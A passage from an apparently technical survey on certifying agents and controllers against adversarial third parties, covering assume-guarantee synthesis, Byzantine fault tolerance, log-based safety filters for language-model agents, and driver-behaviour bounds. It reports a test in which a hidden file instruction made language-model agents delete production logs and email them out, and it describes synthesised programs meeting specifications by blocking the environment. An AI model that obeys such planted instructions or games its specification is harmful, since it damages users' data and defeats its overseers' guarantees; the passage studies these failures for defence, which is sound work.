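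Chatterjee and colleagues also show how to find the smallest set of environment moves to forbid when the aim is to avoid bad states. Their method first finds every state from which the system and its environment could avoid the bad states if they cooperated. It then forbids the environment moves that lead outside this set of states, and no others.

In the shop game without an exit, no balance was safe if the platform could take 2 a week. A cooperative platform would charge nothing, so the two sides together could keep any positive balance safe. The platform can force the balance out of this set only by charging 2 when the agent has a balance of 1. Forbidding this move makes all five balances safe.

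This is the least the designer can assume about the platform, but it is hard to justify because the platform would have to know when the agent had one unit left and limit its fee then. Assuming that the fee never exceeds 1 also makes all five balances safe. This second assumption restricts the platform more, but a contract could guarantee it.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that the program has no obligations if the environment breaks the assumption. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a way to repair a filter while it is running. The method weakens the assumption to allow what the environment has just done, then checks whether the specification is still realisable. If it isn't, the method also weakens the program's obligations.

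The repair can come too late. With the exit available and fees assumed to be at most 1, a shop agent may have a balance of 2. If the platform then charges 2, the balance falls to 1. The repaired model allows fees of 2, and under that model the agent has no safe policy from a balance of 1.

### Programs that make the assumption false

The specification $\psi\to\varphi$ is true whenever the assumption $\psi$ is false, so a program can meet it by preventing the environment from satisfying $\psi$. For example, a purchasing agent might be required to pay every supplier on time, provided that the suppliers keep sending invoices. An agent that blocks all email from suppliers satisfies this specification without paying anyone.

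*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that synthesis tools regularly produce programs that meet their specification by preventing other software from behaving as assumed. In its example, two robots share a maze of six cells. The first robot must keep visiting two opposite corners, assuming the second keeps visiting the other two. Both have to pass through the middle, so without the assumption the second robot could block the way forever. A standard tool produced a strategy in which the first robot could move into one of the second robot's corners and stay there. The second robot could then no longer make its visits, so the first no longer had to make its own.

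Chatterjee and colleagues guard against this by accepting only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the program does. That condition would rule out the maze assumption, even though the assumption is natural. Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption and instead require the program to leave the environment some way to satisfy it at every point in the game. Their algorithm for GR(1) specifications finds such strategies, and the computation it needs grows at the same rate as the usual algorithm's.

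The damage depends on which assumption the program can break. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of automatically synthesised robot controllers, found a specification that let the controller make the environment unable to meet its assumptions. It explains that in GR(1) the program must keep its safety guarantees even if the environment fails to do something it was supposed to do eventually. The robot parked in the corner neglects its task, but it still must not hit anything. If a program can make the environment break a safety assumption, such as a limit on fees, the safety guarantee is lost as well.

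### How many faulty programs a group can tolerate

When an agent works with several programs, the designer can limit how many of them are hostile instead of what each may do. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, found the exact limit for one important task in 1982. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of these participants are faulty. A faulty participant may do anything, including telling different participants different things. All the loyal lieutenants must take the same action, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order. Without signed messages, this is possible with up to $f$ faulty participants exactly when there are at least

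$$3f+1$$

participants in total.

Three participants can't cope with even one fault. Suppose a coordinator tells two buying agents, A and B, either to buy or to wait, and the company loses money if only one of them buys. A hears "buy" from the coordinator, but B reports having heard "wait". If B is lying, the coordinator is loyal and A must buy. A can't tell whether B or the coordinator is lying, so it has to buy in either case. By the same reasoning, B must wait whenever the coordinator tells it to wait. A faulty coordinator can then send "buy" to A and "wait" to B, and only A buys.

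Adding a third buyer solves the problem. Each buyer sends the other two the value it received from the coordinator, then follows the majority of the three values it has. If the coordinator is faulty, all three buyers work correctly and end up with the same three values. If one buyer is faulty, each of the other two has at least two correct copies of the order.

Larger groups also lose their guarantee completely at a precise threshold, just as the warehouse becomes unsafe once customers can outpace its orders. Seven participants can tolerate two faults, but six can't. If an algorithm let six participants tolerate two faults, three participants could each simulate two of the six and tolerate one fault, which is impossible.

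Unforgeable signatures remove the threshold. If every message is signed, B can no longer misreport the coordinator's order, and Lamport and colleagues show that the loyal participants can then agree no matter how many others are faulty.

The designer still has to justify the number $f$. Four agents that run on the same language model may all follow the same malicious instruction, so a design that tolerates one fault could face four at once.

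### Programs that are selfish but not hostile

Counting every misbehaving program as faulty is too pessimistic when most of them are acting in their owners' interests. If every participant gains by cheating, all of them may cheat, and no useful limit on the number of faults will hold. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) proposes a model with three kinds of participant. Altruistic participants follow the rules, rational ones break them only if they gain by it, and Byzantine ones may do anything.

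The model allows any number of rational participants but at most $f$ Byzantine ones among $3f+2$ participants. Suppose 100 programs run a shared service, of which 40 are selfish and 10 are broken or hostile. An ordinary Byzantine design tolerates 33 faults, which is too few because all 50 of these programs count as faults. The design of Aiyer and colleagues tolerates 32, which is enough because only the 10 broken or hostile programs count.

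The design by Aiyer and colleagues needs one more participant than the ordinary design because a participant can have a conflict of interest. Participants take turns proposing a command for the group to carry out. If the proposer is slow, the others may replace its command with a default so that the next turn can begin. A selfish proposer has an incentive to block the replacement and could hold up the group. The design therefore excludes the proposer from the steps that finish its turn, and the extra participant takes its place.

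Other rules remove the gains from cheating. For example, a participant might falsely report that the proposer's command never arrived, because sending the short report uses less bandwidth than sending the command. Aiyer and colleagues therefore make the report as long as the longest possible command. Participants also stop communicating with anyone who fails to send an expected message. A prototype backup service built on these rules stored 100 megabytes across ten machines in under four minutes, and guaranteed recovery even if three of them failed.

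The guarantee is still proved, but the proof depends on knowing what the rational participants want. Aiyer and colleagues assume that these participants benefit from the service in the long run, don't conspire, and follow the rules whenever none of them can gain by being the only one to break them. A program with unknown aims counts as Byzantine, as do selfish programs that collude. If the service stops being worthwhile, rational participants may leave and the group may stop making progress, but those that remain never carry out conflicting commands.

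For a purchasing agent, this model is a compromise between trusting every seller's software and treating all of it as hostile. It suits a closed group better than the open internet, because Aiyer and colleagues rely on a trusted authority to admit members and check their identities. Without that authority, one attacker could join many times.

### A certificate that holds for any agent

The certificate that Baheri and Wei compute from logs treats the agent itself as the opponent. The designer chooses yes-or-no facts, called predicates, to describe the agent's situation, and their current values form the state $s$. For each state, the filter has a list $A(s)$ of permitted tool calls, which always includes HALT, the handover to a human.

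The designer also lists the candidate outcomes of each call, meaning every state it could lead to, and counts how often each one occurred in the logs. Counts from ordinary logs can be biased because an agent's choices depend on earlier results. For example, an agent might give up on a tool after its first failure. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a sample size $n$ for each combination of state and call before looking at the data, and use exactly the first $n$ outcomes.

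The confidence set $C(s,a)$ contains all the odds that the logs don't rule out for call $a$ in state $s$. These are the odds whose total absolute difference from the logged frequencies is at most

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^{c}-2)\,m}{\delta}},$$

where $c$ is the number of candidate outcomes, $m$ the number of combinations with uncertain outcomes, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that any of the sets misses the true odds. If the logs contain fewer than $n$ outcomes for a combination, its set allows any odds at all over the candidates.

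Suppose a payment either goes through correctly or charges the customer twice. The logs contain 4,000 payments with no double charges, there are 100 uncertain combinations, and $\delta$ is 5%. Then $\rho$ is about 0.064. Moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to the other adds two points to the total difference, so the confidence set includes double-charge probabilities of up to 3.2%.

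Let $R_k(s)$ be the highest risk of harm over the next $k$ calls. It is 1 in harmful states and 0 after HALT. In every other state, $R_0=0$ and

$$R_k(s)=\max_{a\in A(s)}\;\max_{q\in C(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}q(s')\,R_{k-1}(s').$$

The recursion uses the most dangerous permitted call and then the most dangerous odds for that call. The theorem states that, with confidence at least $1-\delta$, every agent behind the filter has a probability of at most $R_k(s)$ of causing harm within $k$ calls. It covers agents that remember the whole conversation, choose at random or try to do harm, because none of them can choose more dangerous calls than those the recursion uses. A company can therefore replace its language model without computing a new certificate.

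Baheri and Wei's algorithm builds the filter by first permitting every call, then forbidding calls one at a time until the certified risk is within budget. It gives priority to forbidding calls that lower the risk most for the least loss of useful behaviour. The same logs can be used to choose the filter and to certify it, because the confidence sets don't depend on which calls the filter permits.

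### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a problem where they could compute the true risk. An agent had 16 moves to cross a seven-by-seven grid between opposite corners, and the central block of nine cells was harmful. Moves slipped 16% of the time. Without a filter, the worst agent was almost certain to enter the block. With a filter built from 12,000 logged episodes, the certified risk was 7.2% and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. An adversarial agent entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs.

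They then repeated the procedure on 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk. The certificate was cautious, but became less so with more data. For the same filter, the certified risk fell from 18.9% with 3,000 episodes to 2.3% with 120,000.

The file-system test used predicates such as whether the agent was in a protected directory and whether it had received confirmation. An agent could do harm by giving itself write access to production files before confirmation and then changing them, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message.

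Baheri and Wei tested the filter on seven agents: one scripted agent and six language-model agents, made up of three model sizes at two settings each. They built the filter from the scripted agent's logs. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the share of episodes in which an agent caused harm ranged from 0% to 84.7%, depending on the agent. With the filter, the agents caused no harm in 1,050 episodes, which puts the average rate of harm below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

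Without the filter, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes at one setting. The filter blocked the 39 deletions the attack called for and nothing else, and the model completed its task as often as it had without the filter. A mid-sized model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% with the filter. The model tended to give itself write access too early, and when the filter blocked this, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

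Logs from an unfiltered agent might not have predicted that improvement. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that when blocking changes what an agent proposes next, such logs may not show how the agent will behave with a filter. The safety bound doesn't depend on predicting this behavior because it covers every possible proposal, but a designer who wants to know how useful the filtered agent will be has to run it.

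### Which third parties the bound covers

The bound covers a third party that acts only by influencing the agent's choices. A hidden instruction, a persuasive user or another agent that bargains hard can change only which permitted calls the agent makes, and the theorem already accounts for the worst of those calls. Formally, the agent and its manipulator together form one rule for choosing the next call, and the theorem covers every such rule that obeys the filter, however the manipulator adapts.

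The bound does not cover a third party that changes how the tools respond, because it assumes, as discussed earlier, that the outcome of a call doesn't depend on which agent made it. A payment service that never charged earlier customers twice may do so once it recognises an agent that doesn't check its statements. The recursion picks the worst odds in the confidence set anew at every step, so the bound still covers a service whose odds vary within that set. But the logs don't guarantee that the service's odds will stay within it.

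The bound can cover some of a seller's actions but not others. If the seller uses a message to persuade the agent to make a bad purchase, the bound covers the result, provided the predicates count that purchase as harm. It doesn't cover a price increase that the seller's server makes after the order arrives.

A designer could try to include adaptive tools by replacing each confidence set with all odds over the candidate outcomes $K(s,a)$. The worst odds then put all the probability on the worst candidate, and the recursion becomes

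$$R_k(s)=\max_{a\in A(s)}\;\max_{s'\in K(s,a)}R_{k-1}(s').$$

The environment is now a full opponent that picks the outcome of every call, and every state has a risk of either 0 or 1. For an agent that makes ten payments, the three ways of treating the logs give very different results:

| What the payment service may do | Highest risk of a double charge |
|---|---|
| Repeat the logged frequencies exactly | 0% |
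| Follow any odds in the confidence set | 28% |
| Choose either candidate outcome each time | 100% |

More logs make no difference in the last row. If the risk budget is below 100%, then in every state the agent could reach, the filter must forbid any call that has a harmful state among its candidate outcomes. It can permit all other calls, because the agent can always halt afterwards. If a slip on the grid can carry the agent only to a neighbouring cell, the filter can permit moves along the outer edge, which is two cells away from the harmful block. The agent may reach its goal that way, although the opponent can push it inwards to a cell where it can only halt.

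How much the agent may do therefore depends on how confidently the designer can rule out outcomes. With ordinary confidence sets, listing too many candidate outcomes does little harm. Baheri and Wei report that, on the grid, allowing every cell as a possible outcome of every move only about doubles $\rho$. Against a full opponent, the same list would let any move end in the harmful block, so the only filter left would be the "safe and useless" one that permits nothing except HALT.

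## Limiting what the opponent may do

To certify an agent that can do more than halt, many designers still model the third party as a worst-case opponent but restrict its moves to a set $D(x)$. If the agent starts in the safe set computed for $D(x)$ and obeys its safety filter, it cannot fail as long as the third party's moves stay within $D(x)$. The guarantee ends with the third party's first move outside $D(x)$, even if that move is only slightly outside.

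Bajcsy and Fisac limit the opponent by bounding the user's actions. Engineers have developed such limits furthest for cars and robots that move among people.

### Rules of reasonable conduct

Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turn this duty of care into formulas and call the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They note that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent its neighbours from hitting it, and that a car forbidden from such situations would have to stay in the parking lot. Their model therefore guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident. In the three-car case, the rear driver would be responsible for keeping a distance from the middle car, which would only have to keep its distance from the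 car in front.

That gap must be at least

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is the most it may accelerate before it responds, and $b$ is how hard it brakes afterwards. The front car brakes at no more than $B$, which is at least $b$. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, and the other terms add up to the rear car's.

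Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second and the car ahead brakes at no more than $B$ metres per second squared. If the rear car responds within half a second, without accelerating first, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least $90-450/B$ metres. This is 15 metres for $B=6$ and 45 metres for $B=10$. If $B$ is infinite, the rear car must leave 90 metres, as if the car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such caution would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to choose the numbers. German regulation already lets designers assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared, according to slides from the engineering association IEEE (2022).

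Given limits on what the opponent may do, safety can be proved rigorously. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that a car obeying the rules for driving along a lane never hits the car ahead. Justifying those limits is harder. For common traffic situations, IEEE standard 2846 lists the properties of other road users that a designer must bound, such as speed, braking and reaction time. The bounds must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

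That definition allows a wide range of values. IEEE's review of earlier measurements includes an average speed of 1.5 metres per second for pedestrians at one type of crosswalk and a maximum of 12.4 for people running across the road elsewhere. A pedestrian 6 metres from the car's lane would reach it in four seconds at the lower speed and about half a second at the higher one. A later guide from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose values and update them as a situation develops. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that standard 2846 has no procedure for testing whether a vehicle conforms and doesn't guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe together.

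As with the workshop's seller, a measured rate of occurrence is also weak evidence about third parties that adapt.

### Limits taken from observed behaviour

A designer can also limit the opponent to what people have been observed doing. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) was partly inspired by a Volvo system that brakes for obstacles in city traffic. The Volvo system computes everywhere the car could be within the next half second, which works only at low speed because the region becomes too large at higher speeds.

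Their alternative is to record many drivers and find the narrowest band that contains a chosen share of the paths. They collected 1,000 lane changes from ten people in simulated traffic, then checked how often paths in a validation set stayed inside the band.

| Share of recorded paths the band must contain | Staying in lane: paths inside | Changing lane: paths inside | Changing lane: reduction in size |
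|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 84% | 11% |
| 90% | 72% | 68% | 43% |
| 80% | 63% | 66% | 51% |

The last column compares the band with a generic prediction based on the car's speed. Even the band drawn around every recorded lane change missed 16% of the lane changes in the validation set, although it was only slightly smaller than the generic prediction. *Data-driven reachability analysis for human-in-the-loop systems* (2017) uses driving records to fit disturbance bounds for a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation and reports an accuracy of over 85% for lane changes. Leaving the set seldom means a crash, but a certificate that relied on such a set would often lose its guarantee in ordinary traffic.

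Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, start from a probabilistic model of a person and keep only the actions that are likely enough:

$$D(z)=\{d : P(d\mid z)\ge\delta\}.$$

The state $z$ contains the person's position and the robot's current beliefs, for example about which of two goals the person is walking towards. All actions with a modelled probability above the threshold $\delta$ count as equally possible, so an error in the probabilities matters only if it moves an action across the threshold.

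The predicted region contains every place the person can reach through actions whose true probability is at least $\delta$, provided that the robot also assigns each of those actions a probability of at least $\delta$. In one simulation, the robot believed that a person was heading for one of two goals, but the person walked straight between them. A robot that relied on the full probabilities collided with the person, while one that used the threshold treated walking straight ahead as likely enough and kept clear.

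The threshold excludes rare actions at every step, but over many steps a person is likely to take one. If the excluded actions have a total probability of 1% at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance that a person takes at least one of them within 100 steps is about 63%.

### An opponent that is hostile for a while

Chiu and colleagues, who objected to treating all other drivers as one hostile team, limit how long the other drivers are hostile. Their automated car plans 15 seconds ahead, assuming that the other drivers first try to get close to it, as if dangerously distracted, and then drive normally. When it meets an oncoming car, it barely leaves the middle of its lane if there is no hostile period, but swerves outwards to make room if the period is five seconds.

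In the shop game without an exit, no balance is safe if the platform may charge up to 2 a week forever. Suppose the platform is instead limited to charging up to 2 a week for the first three weeks and at most 1 after that. The balance then falls by at most 3 in total, so balances of 4 and 5 are safe. But the certificate covers only one period of high fees. A shop that starts with 5 may have 2 left after three weeks, and a second such period would bankrupt it.

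Chiu and colleagues' car replans continually, and each plan begins with a new hostile period, so the car is always prepared for trouble in the next few seconds. This isn't a certificate, because their solver finds only an approximate equilibrium in which no driver gains by changing plans slightly. They also suggest choosing the longest hostile period that leaves the car's route nearly unchanged. That rule keeps the car efficient, but it isn't based on how long drivers are actually distracted.

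### Limits that follow the driver

A fixed limit is the same for an attentive driver and a reckless one. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the limit to the driver while the car is on the road. The method covers one robot car and one human driver, for instance at a roundabout.

The method first models the driver as noisily optimal, a form of quantal response in which better manoeuvres are more likely than worse ones. It scores manoeuvres on speed, comfort, lane position, progress and safety, using weights learned from recorded driving. The driver may lead, expecting the robot to adapt, or follow, adapting to the robot's plan. A number $\beta$ describes how consistently the driver chooses good manoeuvres. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the choice is almost random.

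The robot can't directly observe the driver's role or $\beta$. It assigns a probability to each combination of the two roles and three values of $\beta$ (0.1, 1 and 20), and updates these probabilities after each of the driver's actions. If an action is unlikely under the model for both roles, the lowest value of $\beta$ becomes more probable, which lowers the robot's confidence in its model.

Next, the robot takes a sample of manoeuvres the opponent could make over the coming two seconds and estimates the probability of each, given the robot's own plan. It discards those with a probability of 0.001 or less and uses the highest and lowest acceleration and turning rate among the rest as the opponent's limits. The opponent may combine any acceleration and turning rate within these limits, even if no likely manoeuvre combines them.

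Finally, the robot uses these limits in the Hamilton-Jacobi game to find its unsafe set, the states from which the opponent can force a collision within two seconds. To save time, it looks up the set in a precomputed collection. A safety filter takes over when the cars reach the edge of the set. If confidence in the model is low, almost every manoeuvre is predicted to be about equally likely, so the robot discards few and guards against nearly everything the other car can physically do.

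Tian and colleagues compared this filter with one that always used the full action set. They simulated two traffic situations and three kinds of driver, with 20 encounters for each combination. The table gives the override rate, which is how often the filter took control.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full set | Roundabout, adjusted limit | Highway, full set | Highway, adjusted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
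| Behaves as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Behaves as modelled, with noise | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither filter allowed a collision. Both parts of the driver model were necessary. Without the confidence estimate, the robot collided in 25% of its encounters with the driver who ignored it. With a model in which drivers never react to the robot, it had no collisions, but the filter took over about as often as it did with the full set.

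The adjusted limit clearly made the robot less timid around cooperative drivers. The evidence on safety is weaker, since 20 encounters without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%. The driver who ignored the robot also kept the same controls throughout, which gave the robot time to detect this behavior. Tian and colleagues did not test a driver who cooperates at first and then becomes dangerous.

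They also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real cars. The drivers entered the adjusted unsafe set less often than the full one, but they still entered it, even when the limits came from the driver's actual movements over the next two seconds. Some excess caution remains because the opponent still uses whatever moves it has left to cause a collision.

### Limits that depend on the agent's plan

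*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) limits the opponent by predicting how a person will respond to the robot's plan. The plan matters because people often make way for a robot that has clearly committed itself. In one simulation, a person and a robot arm each reach for one of four objects on a table. A neural network uses the robot's plan to predict several possible patterns of movement for the person over the next second, each with a probability. The opponent may use any action within the range of the likely ones.

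The robot's beliefs are part of the game's state, so the robot can plan for how its own uncertainty will change. On average, the limits left the opponent about 40% of the physically possible range in each direction of control, and more than 60% when the person was changing goals. The game has 39 state variables, too many to solve on a grid, so the researchers trained the robot and its opponent with a version of ISAACS.

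| Robot policy | Person's behaviour | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | As predicted | 28.5% | 3.5 s |
| Full action set | As predicted | 1.4% | 2.6 s |
| Limits from predictions | As predicted | 1.9% | 1.9 s |
| Limits from predictions | Never changes goal | 1.8% | 2.0 s |
| Limits from predictions | Heads for the robot's goal | 3.8% | 1.9 s |

Each row comes from 1,000 trials. The prediction-based robot finished faster than the full-set robot, and the trials could not distinguish their collision rates. The prediction-based robot's collision rate doubled when the person always headed for the robot's apparent target, which the predicted limits did not allow for. Even the full-set robot collided in 1.4% of trials, so neither policy should be certified as safe.

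More recent work lets the designer set the width of the limit directly. In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025), a drone plans against the worst human actions within a chosen range around the actions it predicts. It first solves a simplified version of the game, then improves the answer by random search. This is fast enough to run during flight, and people who shared a room with the drone reported feeling safer than with the alternatives. The search may not find the best plan, so this method doesn't certify anything either. Christie and Losey argue that a narrower range keeps the robot from preparing for unrealistic behaviour, though it also makes the robot rely more on its prediction.

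### When the switch comes too late

One safeguard is to watch for violations of the assumed limits and go back to the full action set when one occurs. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy suggest testing a robot that switches to its more cautious policy when predictions get worse. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, describes assuming that others obey traffic law while watching for signs that they don't.

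The trouble is that the full action set has a smaller safe set, and the agent may already be outside it. In the driving example, a car that assumes $B=6$ may follow at 16 metres, one more than it needs. If the car ahead brakes harder than assumed, the follower responds after half a second and brakes as hard as it can:

| Actual braking of the car ahead | Result with a gap of 16 metres |
|---|---|
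| 6 | Stops with 1 metre to spare |
| 6.1 | Collision at 1.7 metres per second |
| 8 | Collision at 8.7 metres per second |
| 10 | Collision at 12 metres per second |

In the last case, the follower would hit the car ahead at about 11 metres per second even if it recognised the violation instantly and braked at the same moment as that car. To be safe against braking at 10 metres per second squared, it needed to be 45 metres behind before the braking began.

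Suppose the third party keeps to the limited set $D$ until a moment of its choosing and may then use any move in the full set $D'$. Because it could switch at the very first moment, a state is safe against all such third parties only if it is safe against $D'$ from the start. The designer therefore has to reserve the full worst-case margin for the switch.

A smaller margin is enough if the designer also limits the violation. Suppose the car ahead may brake at up to 10 for at most one second in total, and otherwise at no more than 6. In the worst case it brakes hard first and stops after 58.3 metres. The follower needs 90 metres to stop, so a gap of just over 31.7 metres is safe. This is about twice the gap for a driver who never brakes harder than 6, but 13 metres less than the gap for one who may brake at 10 throughout.

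The agent can also keep a large margin until it knows more. In another of Bansal and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian either walks nearly straight or wanders at random, and the robot starts out believing that wandering is much more likely. If the pedestrian is in fact walking nearly straight, the robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become confident of this. The longest delay occurs when the pedestrian veers by 15 degrees, which is just likely enough to be allowed under the straight-walking model. The paper proposes guarding against both types of pedestrian until 11.2 seconds have passed. The robot then gives up the extra margin, so it has no protection if the pedestrian's behaviour changes later.

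*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) widens the range of predicted actions as observations fit the prediction less well. The method divides the variance of the prediction by the confidence $\beta$, so a fall from $\beta=1$ to $\beta=0.25$ doubles the range. In the paper's example, another car makes an unexpected U-turn at a junction. An automated car that uses the confidence estimate detects the danger two seconds earlier than one that doesn't, and stops in time to avoid the crash that otherwise occurs.

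The U-turn gave some warning because the other car began to move oddly before it got in the way, but a car that suddenly brakes hard may give none. A third party that wants the agent to fail has a reason to behave normally until the agent is close enough.

### Limits that third parties can learn

An adaptive third party may find out what limits the agent assumes and go just beyond them. In the driving example, anyone who knows the follower's brakes and response time can work out from a gap of 16 metres that braking slightly harder than 6 m/s² will cause a collision. If the limits come from a published standard, the third party can look them up. Fitted and probable-action limits are especially vulnerable because they exclude actions that used to be rare, and an action may become more common once it benefits the third party.

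The best limits are those that something outside the agent enforces. Physics limits the car ahead, because tyres on a dry road can't brake much harder than 10 metres per second squared. Software can limit payments. If the workshop pays with a card that declines any charge above 80 dollars, the seller can't take more than 80 at a time, whatever it has learned about the agent. The workshop then needs more than 800 dollars for ten purchases. The seller could still ask for more and refuse to deliver when the card is declined, so a certificate that also guarantees finished goods has to account for that move.

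A contract can reduce the amount further, even though the seller can still break it. Suppose the seller agrees to charge at most 50 dollars, and an escrow service refunds any excess before the second purchase after the overcharge. Then at most two refunds of 30 dollars each are outstanding at once. The account needs 500 dollars for the agreed prices and 60 to cover pending refunds, so any balance above 560 is safe. This certificate holds even if the seller breaks the contract every week. It depends on the card limit and the escrow service, which are both easier to check than the seller's intentions. Without the card limit, a single charge could empty the account before any refund arrived.

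Penalties alone give weaker support. A seller who gains 30 dollars from each overcharge and expects to be caught one time in ten loses money on average only if the fine exceeds 300 dollars. Even then, the fine deters only a seller who cares about money, knows the odds and can pay. Similarly, the threat of a traffic fine cannot stop a driver who has fallen asleep. A designer who relies on deterrence makes a claim about the third party's motives, which the worst-case model was meant to avoid.

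## Opponents that optimise imperfectly

A designer can leave every move available to the opponent and assume that it often fails to pick the most harmful one. More states then look acceptable, but the designer usually has to accept some chance of failure in them.

### Noise and limited foresight

The standard model of a noisy optimiser is quantal response. If the move $d$ is worth $U(d)$ to the third party, the third party picks it with probability

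$$P(d)=\frac{e^{\lambda U(d)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\lambda U(d')}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how consistently the third party picks its better moves. At $\lambda=0$ all moves are equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the third party almost always picks its best one. Tian and colleagues used a model like this to decide which manoeuvres a robot car could ignore. A designer can also put it directly into the Isaacs recursion, where an average replaces the minimum over the opponent's moves:

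$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_u\sum_d P(d\mid x,u)\,V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

The third party's utility doesn't have to be the agent's loss. In the shop game, the platform might want only revenue, in which case $U$ is the fee. With $\lambda=1$, it charges 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. With $\lambda=3$, it charges 2 in 95% of weeks.

Level-$k$ reasoning limits foresight instead. A level-0 player chooses at random or follows a simple habit, and a level-$k$ player makes the best response to a player of level $k-1$. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) uses a game in which two players each ask for 50 to 70 units and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68,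 a level-2 player for 66, and so on.

If $\sigma_k(x)$ is the move of a level-$k$ opponent, a single predicted move replaces the minimum:

$$\max_u V\big(f(x,u,\sigma_k(x))\big).$$

*Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Guan, Maity and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to two vehicles in a random wind. Once the other vehicle's level of reasoning is fixed, that vehicle can be treated as part of the environment. Each level then needs only a one-player calculation, which makes the problem much easier to compute.

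A cognitive hierarchy mixes the levels. Each player assumes that everyone else reasons less deeply, and the share of players at level $k$ usually follows a Poisson distribution with mean $m$:

$$\alpha(k)=\frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \max_u\sum_k\alpha(k)\,V\big(f(x,u,\sigma_k(x))\big).$$

This formula draws a new level at every step. A real third party probably keeps its level for a while, so the agent can learn it, and the state then has to include the agent's beliefs about the level.

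Training a controller only to win can work better than having it estimate the opponent's level and play the matching response. In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) simulated two pursuers chasing an evader of unknown level on a grid. The pursuers could switch among nine trained responses, one for each possible level. A controller trained only to catch the evader scored 11.2% more than the best one that identified the level and played the matching response. Even a controller that learned the true level partway through did worse if it learned it late, because the pursuers' earlier moves could lead to positions that were rare or absent in the matching response's training.

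### A price on harmful choices

Another model keeps the minimum but charges the opponent for behaving unusually. Let $p$ be a reference distribution over moves, for example how third parties have behaved so far. The opponent may choose any distribution $q$, at a price proportional to the relative entropy

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_d q(d)\log\frac{q(d)}{p(d)},$$

which is zero if $q=p$ and grows as $q$ moves away from $p$. For some $b>0$, the opponent minimises

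$$\mathbb{E}_q[V]+\tfrac1b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $V$ is short for the value of the next state. To find the minimum, let $Z=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-bV}]$ and $q^*(d)=p(d)\,e^{-bV(d)}/Z$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[V]+\tfrac1b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\tfrac1b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)-\tfrac1b\log Z.$$

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. The opponent therefore chooses $q^*$, and the minimum is

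$$-\tfrac1b\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-bV}\big].$$

The distribution $q^*$ is a quantal response, weighted by the reference distribution, by an opponent whose utility is $-V$. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (2018), in *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning*, used this formula in a two-player game because they wanted computer opponents that people could beat. One parameter sets how the opponent plays, from perfectly adversarial through random to perfectly cooperative. They proved that the game has a unique value at every setting of this parameter if later rewards are discounted, and they estimated the parameter from the opponent's moves.

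Suppose that under the reference distribution the next value is 10 with probability 0.99 and −10, which means failure, with probability 0.01.

| $b$ | Chance that the opponent picks failure | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.80 |
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 9.38 |
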